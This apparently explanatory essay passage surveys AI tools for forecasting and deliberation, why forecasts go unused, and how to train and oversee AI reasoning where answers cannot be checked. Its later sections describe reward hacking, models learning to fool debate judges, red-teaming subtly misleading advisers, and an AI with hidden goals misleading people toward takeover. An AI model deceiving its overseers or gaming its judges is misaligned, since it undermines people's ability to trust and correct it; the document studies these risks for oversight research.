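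Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that developers could already build several very useful epistemic tools on existing models but haven't done so. Two years earlier, according to the article, the main obstacle was the quality of the models. The claim about usefulness is hard to check, because nobody can measure how useful a product is before it exists. Low demand could explain why companies haven't built the tools, but that would be a reason to work on increasing demand rather than to expect the market to solve the problem.

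Markets will probably also leave gaps. A tool that helps prevent a war benefits millions of people who never paid for it, so its developer earns much less than the tool is worth to the world. Qureshi expects companies to build forecasting tools for financial trading, but sees much less commercial pressure to forecast other things or help people reason about ethics.

In a comment on the forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that prediction markets offer no good way to ask what effect a policy would have. He added that they give traders weak incentives to forecast the distant future or very unlikely events, and discourage them from explaining their reasons. For example, a trader who knows why a treaty will collapse can make money by keeping quiet about it. The chief executive has an interest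 in pointing out these gaps, because his institute specialises in policy and longer-range forecasts, but all three are plausible.

Another reply is to accept a short-lived gain and hope it comes at the right time. Suppose a government department gets a forecasting system six months earlier than it otherwise would, and a crisis in which the system would help is equally likely to come in any month of the next five years. The crisis then has a 10 per cent chance of coming during those six months. A team that regained its lead with every new generation of models could be ahead whenever the crisis came, but someone would have to fund it for all five years. This reply is therefore a much better argument for steady funding, or for a push when danger seems close, than for a single early grant.

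A project may have a lasting effect even if a competitor overtakes it. Qureshi suggests that it could attract investment or build up knowledge, which would bring forward the next milestone and later ones. Displacement, the opposite effect, is also plausible, because companies that see a successful early product may conclude that someone else has already won, rather than that there is money to be made. Funders will probably do better to support products that show there are customers than free ones that take the customers away.

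### Choosing work that lasts

Finnveden expects that a lot of work on AI forecasting and analysis will improve the tools quickly but won't matter after a couple of years. He therefore tests a project by asking whether more computing power would make it unnecessary and whether industry would do it anyway. The answers for particular projects are roughly these:

| Project | Will more computing power make it unnecessary? | Will industry do it anyway? |
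|---|---|---|
| Writing fixed steps for a forecasting system | Probably | Often |
| Learning to train models on AI-generated data | No | Yes |
| Building AI agents that can work for longer | No | Yes |
| Generating forecasting questions automatically | No, it becomes more useful | Increasingly |
| Finding out which arguments lead people to the truth | No, it needs human participants | Mostly not |
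| Training a model on documents in date order | No | Not without earlier trials |

The last project would produce the models that developers need for long-range backtesting. A developer would train a model on documents ordered from oldest to newest and save copies along the way, each of which would contain no information about later events. Finnveden wants people to start early because an AI company would have to choose this order before beginning an expensive training run. The company would be unlikely to take the risk without small trials showing that the method didn't make the model worse.

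Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give similar advice in the Forethought appendices. They favour work that will be slow to automate because it involves people or fixed-length experiments on living things. They also prefer good datasets to software designed around one model, since developers can use the data with later models.

But the results of these tests change over time. When Finnveden recommended automatic question generation in August 2024, few people were doing it. Since then, several developers have trained models on such questions, and startups have raised millions of dollars to sell AI forecasts. *AI for AI for Epistemics* concludes that the appetite to invest in forecasting "probably already exists". The tests can also conflict. Projects that make good use of computing power often suit the largest AI companies best, so a small non-profit has to find something that scales well but doesn't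 interest those companies.

Finnveden sees some value even in projects that fail his tests. The staff gain skills that help them improve later models faster, and a working demonstration might convince an AI company or government to invest. But he is only somewhat enthusiastic about demonstrations, because he isn't sure they change minds. An executive's expectations may depend much more on how clever the latest chatbot seems.

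### People and money

The field is small, though nobody seems to have counted it properly. Qureshi finds "only a handful of projects" building these tools and calls the effort tiny compared with the billions of dollars that companies spend on general AI agents. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, held with the AI research company Elicit, drew about 40 participants, who built nine projects and competed for $10,000.

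Forecasting has received much more money than the other tools, mostly for work with human forecasters. Much of the philanthropic money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The forecasting figures below come from *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* and the comments on it.

| Money | Amount | Who gave the figure |
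|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist funding for forecasting so far | Nearly $100 million | The post's author |
| Grants from Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund in 2025 | $15.9 million | A commenter |
| Yearly forecasting grants from funders focused on AI and the long-term future | Perhaps $10 million | Another commenter |
| Investment in the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket | Billions of dollars each | The post's author |
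| Yearly trading on all prediction markets | About $500 billion | The post's author |

These figures are rough. The author, who once ranked first on the forecasting platform Manifold, added up grants from public spreadsheets. A commenter from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, said the centre had not received the millions reported in the post, and the author agreed to correct the post. The $500 billion is the total value of trades, which is far more than the markets earn. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has since closed its Forecasting Fund, but the author still expects Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants a year in 2026 and 2027.

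The commercial sums are enormous by comparison, but they buy few forecasts that would help with a catastrophe. The post criticizes prediction markets for offering odds on the performance of individual basketball players and on whether Bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. It argues that if forecasting were useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters and important questions instead of platforms. An economist might reply that nobody has a commercial reason to pay for answers that benefit everyone. Both could be right, but the criticism shows that "neglected" is a poor description of forecasting as a whole. Human forecasting has had a decent amount of philanthropic money, and funders can reasonably ask what it achieved.

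The gap looks larger for deliberation and negotiation. Large companies have begun to use automated negotiators, but negotiating prices with suppliers has little in common with negotiating limits on AI between two governments. The Waves project's €1 million is a lot of money for AI-assisted public consultation, but would be a negligible sum for either of the big prediction markets.

### A few hundred people or 30 per cent?

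Supporters of the tools disagree about how many people should work on them. 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred more, and rates the career path only "sometimes recommended". In their main paper for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications, and that more than half might reasonably do so once the applications are "a big deal".

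Forethought's main argument is that if AI takes over most important research and analysis, someone who directs even a little of that work towards safety could achieve more than by doing the research personally. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also think few people have explored this area relative to its importance, and that entering a field early brings an advantage. They add that people can build tools in parallel, whereas people trying to influence politics often compete for access to the same few decision-makers.

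Qureshi is more cautious because the field is immature. Nobody knows which projects will be useful, some will probably achieve very little, and some could do harm. A good project is one that companies would neglect, that doesn't advance dangerous capabilities and that is hard to misuse, but these qualities are difficult to judge in advance. There are also few jobs, so newcomers may have to start their own organisations. Qureshi therefore wants a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to go first, and more to follow if the field proves promising. The profile notes that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the work.

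The two positions are closer than they look. Thirty per cent of the people working on existential risk would be 300, which is a few hundred, if the field had 1,000 people, and 1,500 if it had 5,000. The organisations also count different work. Forethought's 30 per cent includes people who work on risk-targeted tools or prepare their existing work for automation, such as an alignment researcher who records her experiments so that an AI system can learn to run them. The 80,000 Hours profile covers only epistemic and coordination tools, and leaves automated alignment research to its other profiles.

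There is still disagreement about how quickly the field can make good use of new people. 80,000 Hours' caution seems justified, at least for epistemic and coordination tools. A thousand people could build prototypes in parallel, but many of them would then be competing to get the same few AI companies and government departments to adopt their work.

### Why accurate forecasts went unused

Governments have had good forecasts before and mostly ignored them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed national security professionals to find out why US intelligence agencies hadn't made systematic use of prediction markets or prediction polls. (A prediction poll combines many people's probability estimates without any betting.) The researchers found this surprising because these methods often predict events more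 accurately than traditional intelligence analysis.

In the interviews, Samotin and colleagues identified three main obstacles: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge about the platforms. More accurate forecasts wouldn't remove any of them.

Having a forecasting method and evidence that it worked was not enough to make the intelligence agencies change, and people familiar with intelligence work have continued to ask them to. Stratman, Patel and Scannell's *Intelligence After Next*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, recommends that the agencies add a large forecasting platform to their methods. In December 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposed a new programme to build on crowd forecasting research that the US intelligence leadership had already funded. *Limits of Prediction*,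 an article published by the CIA, argues that agencies need to "reform their cultures", change which kinds of analysis they value most, and teach their customers what analysis can do for them.

*Why forecasting fails decision makers* describes similar problems in Britain. Its author, who now runs the Swift Centre, led the team responsible for the Treasury's economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He writes that the British government and US intelligence both closed their internal forecasting markets.

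In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. Forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. People who had built AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted a probability.

Even a useful probability, such as a 35 per cent chance of a bank failing, may never reach a minister, because the minister's private office or a senior official checks the analyst's document first and may send it back as too technical. The author worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. The Bank of England and a training team that serves 50,000 officials were interested in his work, but he couldn't find funding for the workshops they wanted, or to keep going through the six months that procurement would take.

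He argues that the main benefit of forecasting comes from the discussion. If two advisers both say that a policy will "probably" work, they seem to agree. If one says 90 per cent and the other 50, they have found a disagreement they can investigate. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, who works for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, heard much the same while looking into a grant to a security think tank. Almost everyone he spoke to saw accurate forecasts as a side effect of a process that made people ask better questions and explain their reasoning. He knows of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63 and 65 per cent.

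*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* (2024) also blames the missing explanations. It argues that the reasons and models behind a forecast are often worth more than the forecast itself, but that forecasting platforms lose most of them. The post is partly an advertisement, since it offers the startup FutureSearch's AI system as a remedy, but its argument fits what the former Treasury official found.

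The evidence on private companies is thinner. Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods are useful, but not enough for a newcomer who has mastered them to outcompete people with long experience in an industry. Established firms can therefore ignore the methods without losing much business. The Founders Pledge commenter argues that financial firms could profit from slightly better forecasts, so they would pay human forecasters much more than they do if forecasters were that valuable.

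This history has two possible explanations. Institutions may have been too slow or too political to use valuable forecasts, in which case AI tools will meet the same resistance. Or the forecasts may have addressed the wrong questions and lacked supporting reasoning, in which case a better product would sell. The interviews with intelligence staff mostly support the first explanation, and the former Treasury official gives evidence for both.

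### Would AI forecasts do better?

Finnveden doubts that the failure of human forecasting predicts the failure of AI forecasting. People in AI already measure their systems with numbers, so they don't need a change of culture to ask a system for probabilities and score them. AI systems will eventually have many other advantages over human experts too, which will give organisations strong reasons to switch to them.

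His first reason is mostly about the people who make forecasts. An AI developer may be happy to score a system's probabilities, but the private office that sends back documents for being too technical won't change its habits because a machine wrote them. The second reason is stronger, but it better supports the claim that officials will use the tools "eventually", as Finnveden puts it, than the claim that they will use them in time. If AI advisers win over governments only when they clearly outperform human experts at most things, governments may not start to use them until around the time that AI becomes dangerous, or later.

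AI could remove several of the other obstacles sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Policy researchers could then ask the exact questions they care about and get a detailed explanation with every answer. They could also give the system confidential documents, an ability that decision-makers have told the institute is especially important to them. An official who doesn't know what to ask could have the system suggest fifty questions.

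But AI forecasts that take little effort to get might also lack some of what made human forecasting useful. If the main benefit comes when two advisers discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, a department that only asks an AI for the number won't get that benefit. Developers could avoid this by having the system collect the advisers' own estimates first and show them where they differ. Such a system would be closer to a deliberation tool than to a search engine, and developers would have to choose to build it that way, because a more capable model wouldn't by itself change the design.

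Another commenter, an economist, suggested that if people don't use forecasts as much as they should, AI systems might use them in their own work. An AI agent that plans a company's purchases could request a hundred forecasts without anyone having to persuade a manager to use them. This may be the quickest route to wide use, but mainly in routine tasks that companies already automate. It would do little for a cabinet or board that still makes its own decisions.

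Finnveden would like AI forecasters to help governments, but suspects it is better to improve the tools elsewhere first, because working with governments involves more friction. He holds this view weakly and would welcome disagreement from someone who knows government better. The former Treasury official's experience suggests one reason to disagree. If procurement alone takes six months, and teaching officials what the tool is for takes longer, a team that waits for a polished product before starting either will delay the tool's use by all that time. *AI for AI for Epistemics* similarly recommends getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't yet very good.

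Adoption may soon cause more of the delay than building the tools. Forethought expects that as AI systems do more research and programming, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The delay from building could then shrink to weeks, but the time a ministry needs to decide whom to trust is unlikely to shrink nearly as much.

### The lesson of the internet

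Wide use might not bring the benefits either. A commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* compared AI to the internet and guessed that people who try to steer AI towards better reasoning will have about as much influence as internet activists had on the internet.

Another commenter, who first went online in the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as cooperative. People kept to informal rules of behaviour, reputations mattered, and many systems worked without anyone in charge. In this account, that changed some time after Facebook launched, when companies began measuring how often people visited and found that anger kept them coming back. Language models may now be at a similar early stage. The commenter already saw models that flattered users, cheated or lied, and expected commercial and national security pressures to make this worse.

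If this history is right, an early period of good use proves little about what will happen once companies optimise a product for profit. But the argument applies much more to some tools than others. Social media companies sell their users' attention, so they gain from anything that holds it. A government department that pays for forecasts wants them to be right, and can compare them with what happened. A free fact-checking assistant funded by advertising would have incentives much more like Facebook's.

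In what appears to be his reply, Douglas added that people were still very far from fully using what the internet had made possible. He suggested trying weaker versions of AI coordinators now so that people are readier to adopt strong ones later.

### Known uses in major decisions

AI companies and governments show some signs of growing interest in forecasts. In his comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says its work has informed AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs before it develops or releases more capable models. He also says the institute has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American government agencies. The commenter from the Swift Centre reports working with leading AI companies,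 and with a British minister's team on a central part of its policy.

Neither account gives enough detail for anyone else to check it. Confidentiality is normal in this kind of work, so the lack of detail isn't suspicious in itself. But both organisations depend on people believing that forecasts influence decisions, and neither account covers what a company or minister would have done without the forecast. The post's author asked for this kind of evidence and could reasonably remain unconvinced.

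The best public example is modest. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. According to the chief executive, this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder's public announcement cites the tournament. So a forecast affected how a large organisation spent its money, but that organisation was a philanthropic funder that already believed in forecasting. The former Treasury official complains that even effective altruist groups, which champion forecasting, rarely use it for their own decisions. One reader of *Why forecasting fails decision makers* offered an exception, an animal welfare fund that forecasts the results of its grants.

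Most of these examples also involve human forecasters. For AI systems, the chief executive reports that ForecastBench's results "generated interest among senior decision-makers in U.S. national security", but he can't share what they did as a result. Mantic's work for the British government and Camden's consultation on social care show that public bodies are willing to try AI tools, but neither is a public example of an AI forecast, mediator or fact-checker changing a major decision about AI or any other catastrophic risk.

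## Can AI reasoning be improved where answers cannot be checked?

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from training on problems whose answers software can check. To train a model on mathematics, developers have it attempt each problem many times, compare its answers with the correct one, and adjust the model to make the reasoning behind its successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat this on an enormous scale. The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also works for programming, because software can run the code and test it.

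The method doesn't work for a question such as whether two governments should agree to limit AI training for five years, because there is no known correct answer to check against and the governments will only see the results of the option they choose. If training mostly improves AI where feedback is quick and easy to get, AI will become good at inventing dangerous technologies before it becomes good at advising people what to do about them. Money may not be enough to change this order, because the order results from how training works and not just from a lack of interest in better advice.

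### The argument from cheap feedback

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has warned about this for years. Forethought interviewed him about whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. A critical comment on an earlier Forethought article about AI and public reasoning, apparently also by Dai, gives an example. The commenter can't give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions are reasonable, and trust the answer. He thinks any improvement in this has been imperceptible, while AI has made leaps in mathematics and coding. He also counts manipulation among the skills for which feedback is easy to get, because a system can quickly learn which arguments sound plausible to its users.

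One explanation is that AI models learn much less than people do from each example. Developers make up for this with huge amounts of data, which they can generate for games, mathematics and code, but not for philosophy or long-range strategy.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared the problem to early image generators, which drew most things well but gave people four or six fingers. However, anyone can count fingers, so developers could see the mistake and tell when they had fixed it, while a bad philosophical argument may look fine even to the person who asked for it.

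Training on checkable answers might also make a model worse at other kinds of thinking. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog post, developers usually give a model the same reward for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly, it earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it doesn't know. The post reports that OpenAI's o3 model made up answers to 33 per cent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for its predecessor, o1. Developers could discourage guessing by taking off a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess would average −0.6 points. But this only works directly on questions with known answers, and the right response to a question about ethics may be that nobody knows or that the question is confused.

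The post also suggests that this training narrows a model's range of ideas. On some mathematics and coding benchmarks, models with this training do better than the original models when given one attempt, but solve fewer problems when given many. Other researchers dispute this, and have found that longer training can expand what a model can solve. The author knows of no test that compares versions of a model from different stages of training on philosophy or other open-ended work, so the claim about philosophy is a guess. The same training teaches models to check their steps and keep a long argument coherent, and a good adviser needs to do both.

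One commenter replied to Dai that they expected models to improve at metacognition, which means noticing and correcting weaknesses in their own thinking, and that developers are already trying several ways to achieve this. Dai sees some hope if the current approach fails outside mathematics and coding. Developers would then have to find another route to very capable AI, and that route might produce systems that reason at least as well as people where feedback is scarce.

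A reader commenting on the same article in Forethought's newsletter gave a more practical reply, that most of the work of finding out what is true is checking. Someone has to trace a claim to its source, see what evidence it depends on, and gather the best arguments for and against it. AI can make this clerical work far more widely available without new insights, and a person can check each step. For example, a minister's adviser could ask an AI which of a report's forty claims depend on a single study, then open the study to confirm the answer.

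This reply is convincing for fact-checking and analysis of public sources. It's less helpful when people agree on the evidence but disagree about what follows from it, as they often do about the risk of AI takeover. The same commenter thinks getting people to care about accuracy may be an even bigger part of the problem than helping them achieve it.

### What Finnveden wants AI to be better at

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden wants AI to be better at understanding the world relative to building new technologies, one of three contrasts he uses to describe the progress he hopes for. He uses this measure to judge whether protective tools are ahead.

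He also wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. If a system could convince an official that a virus was dangerous as easily as that it was harmless, its success would not be evidence for either claim. People would have more reason to believe a claim the system defended well if it struggled to defend false ones. Finnveden cites an early test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of the truth, but models have become much more capable since then.

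He also distinguishes knowledge that developers can use from knowledge that only the AI can use. Suppose a company trains a system to predict share prices. The system might develop a very good understanding of politics and technology, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. They couldn't ask it to apply that understanding to a treaty. If the system had goals of its own, it could use knowledge that its developers didn't know it had, which would make a takeover more likely.

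In each case the less desirable skill is easier to measure. For example, a developer can more easily find out whether users changed their minds than whether they were right to do so. Training will therefore tend to favour persuasion over truth, building over understanding, and narrow results over knowledge that people can use, unless someone deliberately works to correct this.

Finnveden hopes that understanding can be sped up separately from building because it has worse feedback, less precise mathematics, messier evidence and more politics. Recent progress in AI forecasting suggests that the lack of feedback is the most important of these differences. Questions about elections and wars are political, imprecise and full of messy evidence, but they are answered within a few months, and AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on them. If messiness or politics were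 the main obstacle, AI should have struggled with these questions too.

The first reason makes separate acceleration possible but also difficult. A better way to judge uncheckable answers would help policy analysis much more than chip design, where engineers can already test their work. Partly for this reason, Finnveden recommends research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. But a new way of judging these answers is hard to test, because its judgments can't be compared with known answers. The other three reasons seem easier to address. Developers can use questions with known answers to train a model to combine evidence from many fields or to test it for political bias.

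### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Finnveden's most detailed proposal is for forecasts of events more than a year away. AI systems can practise on a huge number of automatically generated questions about tomorrow's news. There will be fewer useful results for questions that take 1 to 12 months to resolve, but he thinks there will be enough to find out which kinds of reasoning work. For longer-range questions, he expects no outcomes to train on at all, so people will have to judge the reasoning themselves. The plan has four steps:

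1. Developers instruct different AI systems to use different strategies on questions that resolve in 1 to 12 months, and check that each system really follows its instructions.
2. They wait for the results and see which kinds of argument, and which ways of working with human users, led to accurate forecasts.
3. They express what they learn as rules that people can understand, such as how far to trust an argument from analogy.
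4. People use these rules to judge, and to train, AI systems that forecast events years away.

The third step matters because a person can think about whether a rule still makes sense over ten years, which nobody could do with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to produce good forecasts.

The plan is most likely to fail at the fourth step. Suppose a certain kind of coalition government has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing in any month. The chance that it survives for n months is 0.97ⁿ, which is 91 per cent for three months, 69 per cent for a year and only about 3 per cent for ten years. Two forecasters could both do well on three-month questions, one by giving the status quo about a 90 per cent chance and the other by estimating the monthly risk and applying it to the whole period. For ten years, the first would still forecast about 90 per cent and the second about 3 per cent, and no number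 of three-month questions could show which method was right.

Questions that take a year to resolve would reveal the first forecaster's error, because that forecaster would still say about 90 per cent when the correct figure was 69. Researchers can therefore test part of the fourth step by learning rules from the shortest questions and trying them on longer ones. But this test wouldn't reveal a change that has hardly begun. If AI made governments much less stable from the third year onwards, both forecasters would be too confident, and neither could have seen it coming from the data. This isn't a remote possibility, because forecasters have already underestimated AI progress year after year while doing well on other subjects.

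The second step may also be harder than it sounds, as Metaculus found when it tried to link its bots' features to their scores. Thousands of automatically generated questions would give researchers much more evidence about each system. But researchers would also need to vary one strategy at a time, and the builders of competing bots have no reason to do that.

Backtesting models trained only on old documents would test long-range forecasts more directly. Finnveden imagines a capable model with no knowledge of the last 3 years, or perhaps the last 30 or 300. For the longer periods, developers would need a lot of artificial training text, and the models that write it could leak information about later events into it. Each period also has only one outcome to test forecasts against, and none included AI systems that could do most human work.

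Finnveden would also have a red team try to make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible on the 1-to-12-month questions. If people who took the advice made terrible forecasts without noticing, developers should assume that an AI with hidden goals could do the same on longer-range questions. This test is useful even if the rest of the plan fails, because it could show that people aren't ready to rely on such advice.

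The same idea could apply to questions that will never have an outcome. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes researcher Carl Shulman's plan to build many very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. Some would put more weight on intuition, for example, and others on simple theories. Developers would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers philosophical questions.

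Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good scientific reasoning may consist mostly of finding simple theories that fit the data, while good moral reasoning may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Even great success in physics would not show that a system had those intuitions. He gives about 60 per cent odds that people could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't say when, which matters as much as the odds for tools that need to arrive before dangerous AI.

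### Letting AI systems argue

Debate is the best-studied way to help people judge answers they couldn't work out for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope a false claim will be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and a judge questions it. A person who asks a chatbot for advice is in much the same position as the judge. Experiments from 2023 and 2024, summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), found that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the judges were people, many of their mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

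*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' accuracy after a debate with what they believed beforehand. This separates the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Humans, on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
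| GPT-5.2, in one setting | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the same setting | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The human judges improved a lot, although they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, since the p-value for that was 1.0. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that lessons from one kind of question will carry over to another, though a single experiment can't rule it out. The AI judges started with far more correct answers, so they had less room to improve, but this doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

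Developers could also use debate to produce the reward when they train a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether a weaker AI judge gives better rewards for a stronger model's answers when it also sees a critic's argument. The paper compared this with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer, and found that the critic's argument helped. It also cites less reassuring research from 2025 on four games, including debate, a war game and a search for back doors hidden in code, in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in all four games supervision became less successful as the stronger system improved.

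*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests whether training models through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks from its judge without doing the task well. The researchers had a weaker AI judge supervise a stronger model on mathematics problems, then checked automatically whether highly marked answers were correct. Debate kept the judge's performance stable. But accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers can achieve, and debate took more training steps to reach its peak.

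The researchers also expect models to learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. They warn that in subjects without an objective answer, it may be much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

All of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can tell whether a judge was right. They support using debate for hard questions that someone could eventually check. Using debate to decide whether a government should trust an AI company requires the same leap as the fourth step of Finnveden's plan.

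### Smaller steps and written criteria

Another approach is to break an argument into steps small enough for people to check. Finnveden hopes that people could then reject an AI system's unsupported claims but believe an argument after spot-checking it. How well this works depends on whether the mistakes are accidental. If 20 of an argument's 200 steps are wrong, someone who checks 20 at random has nearly a 90 per cent chance of finding a mistake. If an AI system has planted a single false step, the chance is only 10 per cent. An opposing system that could locate the false step would be much more useful, which is a reason to combine this approach with debate.

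Dai points out that philosophical arguments also multiply too quickly for anyone to check them all. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth round of replies alone contains 59,049 arguments. At ten minutes each, a person would need about five working years to read them. An AI system could choose the most important ones, but then the reader would depend on its judgement. Dai adds that philosophers who have read the same arguments often still disagree about the conclusion, so checking every step may not settle the question even when it's possible.

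Judges can also grade an answer against written criteria. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes that trained philosophers should grade a model's reasoning and ignore its verdict, checking whether it identified false premises, weighed the alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. For instance, they might ask why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, and give credit to a model that answers that he didn't. Bentham's Bulldog also wants philosophers to grade competence, not agreement with their own views.

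People can use written criteria to assess reasoning even when they can't check the answer. An official may not know whether a ten-year forecast is right, but can see whether it includes a base rate and what would change the conclusion. But a model could learn to satisfy the criteria without reasoning any better. For example, it could add a paragraph on alternative views to every answer, even if those views never affect its conclusion. Both proposals describe how grading might work but don't report results.

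Bentham's Bulldog suggests repeating the process with AI judges. Philosophers would train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are, and these would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves. But the same would have to be true of every generation of systems, and Forethought's Moorhouse doubts that they can evaluate one another well enough. If each generation preserved 95 per cent of what the previous one judged correctly and never repaired a mistake, about 60 per cent would be left after ten generations.

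### When the judges are satisfied but wrong

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls the resulting danger epistemic misalignment, where a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing, because its developers had no ground truth to correct it with. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

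An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a tool writes 100 policy arguments, half of them sound and half flawed. Expert judges approve 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the flawed ones, so they approve 60 arguments, of which 45 are sound. The developers then train the tool to win approval. Half its arguments are still flawed, but it has learned to make them look as good as the sound ones, so the judges now approve 90 per cent of both kinds. Approval rises from 60 to 90 per cent, while the share of approved arguments that are sound falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The developers would see only the rise in approval and would probably conclude that the tool had improved.

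The tool in this example has no goals of its own, and nobody meant to mislead the judges. An AI system that wanted power could deliberately mislead people on the questions they can't check. Forethought's own example of a possible mistake is that people who trusted bad philosophical advice about digital minds might hand the future to AI systems that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. They might never find out which mistake they had made.

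AI judges could make the problem harder to notice. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* warns that a model trained to satisfy an AI judge of philosophy will move towards the judge's existing views. Human judges would avoid this, but their time will become relatively more expensive as AI takes over more of development, so developers will be tempted to use fewer of them. If people come to rely on the tool in the meantime, trust lock-in could keep it in use even after someone finds the fault.

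The danger varies widely between tools. Forethought is less worried about forecasting, where developers can score most answers, although it makes an exception for very long-range forecasts. It is most worried about conceptual research, such as work on what consciousness is or what would count as a good future. People often can't tell whether a new distinction has clarified a problem or just feels satisfying.

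Forethought also thinks most tools can become fairly useful without running into this problem, because they can rely on the generally sensible judgement of the models they use. The problem arises when developers try to improve a tool well beyond that level without a reliable way to tell what counts as better. This suggests using AI now to check sources, find missing arguments and explain disagreements, while being much more careful about training it based on whether people approve of its conclusions.

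Finnveden suggests a way to catch some of this drift. Researchers could have people discuss a subject with an AI system, then test them on related questions whose answers are known. If they did consistently worse than people who hadn't used the system, the system might be misleading them. A system could still pass this test and be wrong about questions with no known answers, particularly if it could distinguish them from the ones researchers can check.

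## Can funders and builders bring the date forward?

People can get an AI tool into use sooner by finding out what is holding it up and putting money or effort into fixing that. In their main paper for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose four methods, each aimed at a different cause of delay. They point out that anyone can usually start on these without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous use of AI may require many parties to agree.

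### Data and tests

Developers need examples of a task done well, or at least a way to tell good work from bad. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest, for example, collecting a dataset of known errors to build an assistant that helps people avoid serious mistakes. They also suggest saving the working notes and conversations behind a field's published papers to automate research in that field.

A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a way to score them, can speed up a tool's development in two ways. If software does the scoring, an AI system can practise on its own, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. Developers also compete for high scores, so the benchmark attracts work that its builders don't have to pay for. A benchmark for AI negotiators could use invented disputes and give the scoring software each side's preferences. In the earlier example of the buyer and the supplier,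 the halfway compromise was worth 14 points in total and the best deal 20, so an AI that found only the compromise would score 70 per cent.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) attempts a harder test, of how language models influence their users' political opinions. Political questions have no answer key, so the researchers used deliberative polls, which measure people's opinions before and after they discuss an issue in depth. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four large American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held between 2019 and 2023, then ran a randomised experiment to find out whether language models shifted people's views on them in a similar way. A good result would show that a model affects people much as deliberation does, which would be reassuring about manipulation but wouldn't prove that either one leads people to the truth.

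The project could reuse the polls because the Stanford lab had already done the slow part by running more than 150 of them. A team might build a benchmark in months if it has the data it needs, but it could take years if people have to produce the data first. Developers then need more time to improve their systems. But good data stays useful when better models arrive.

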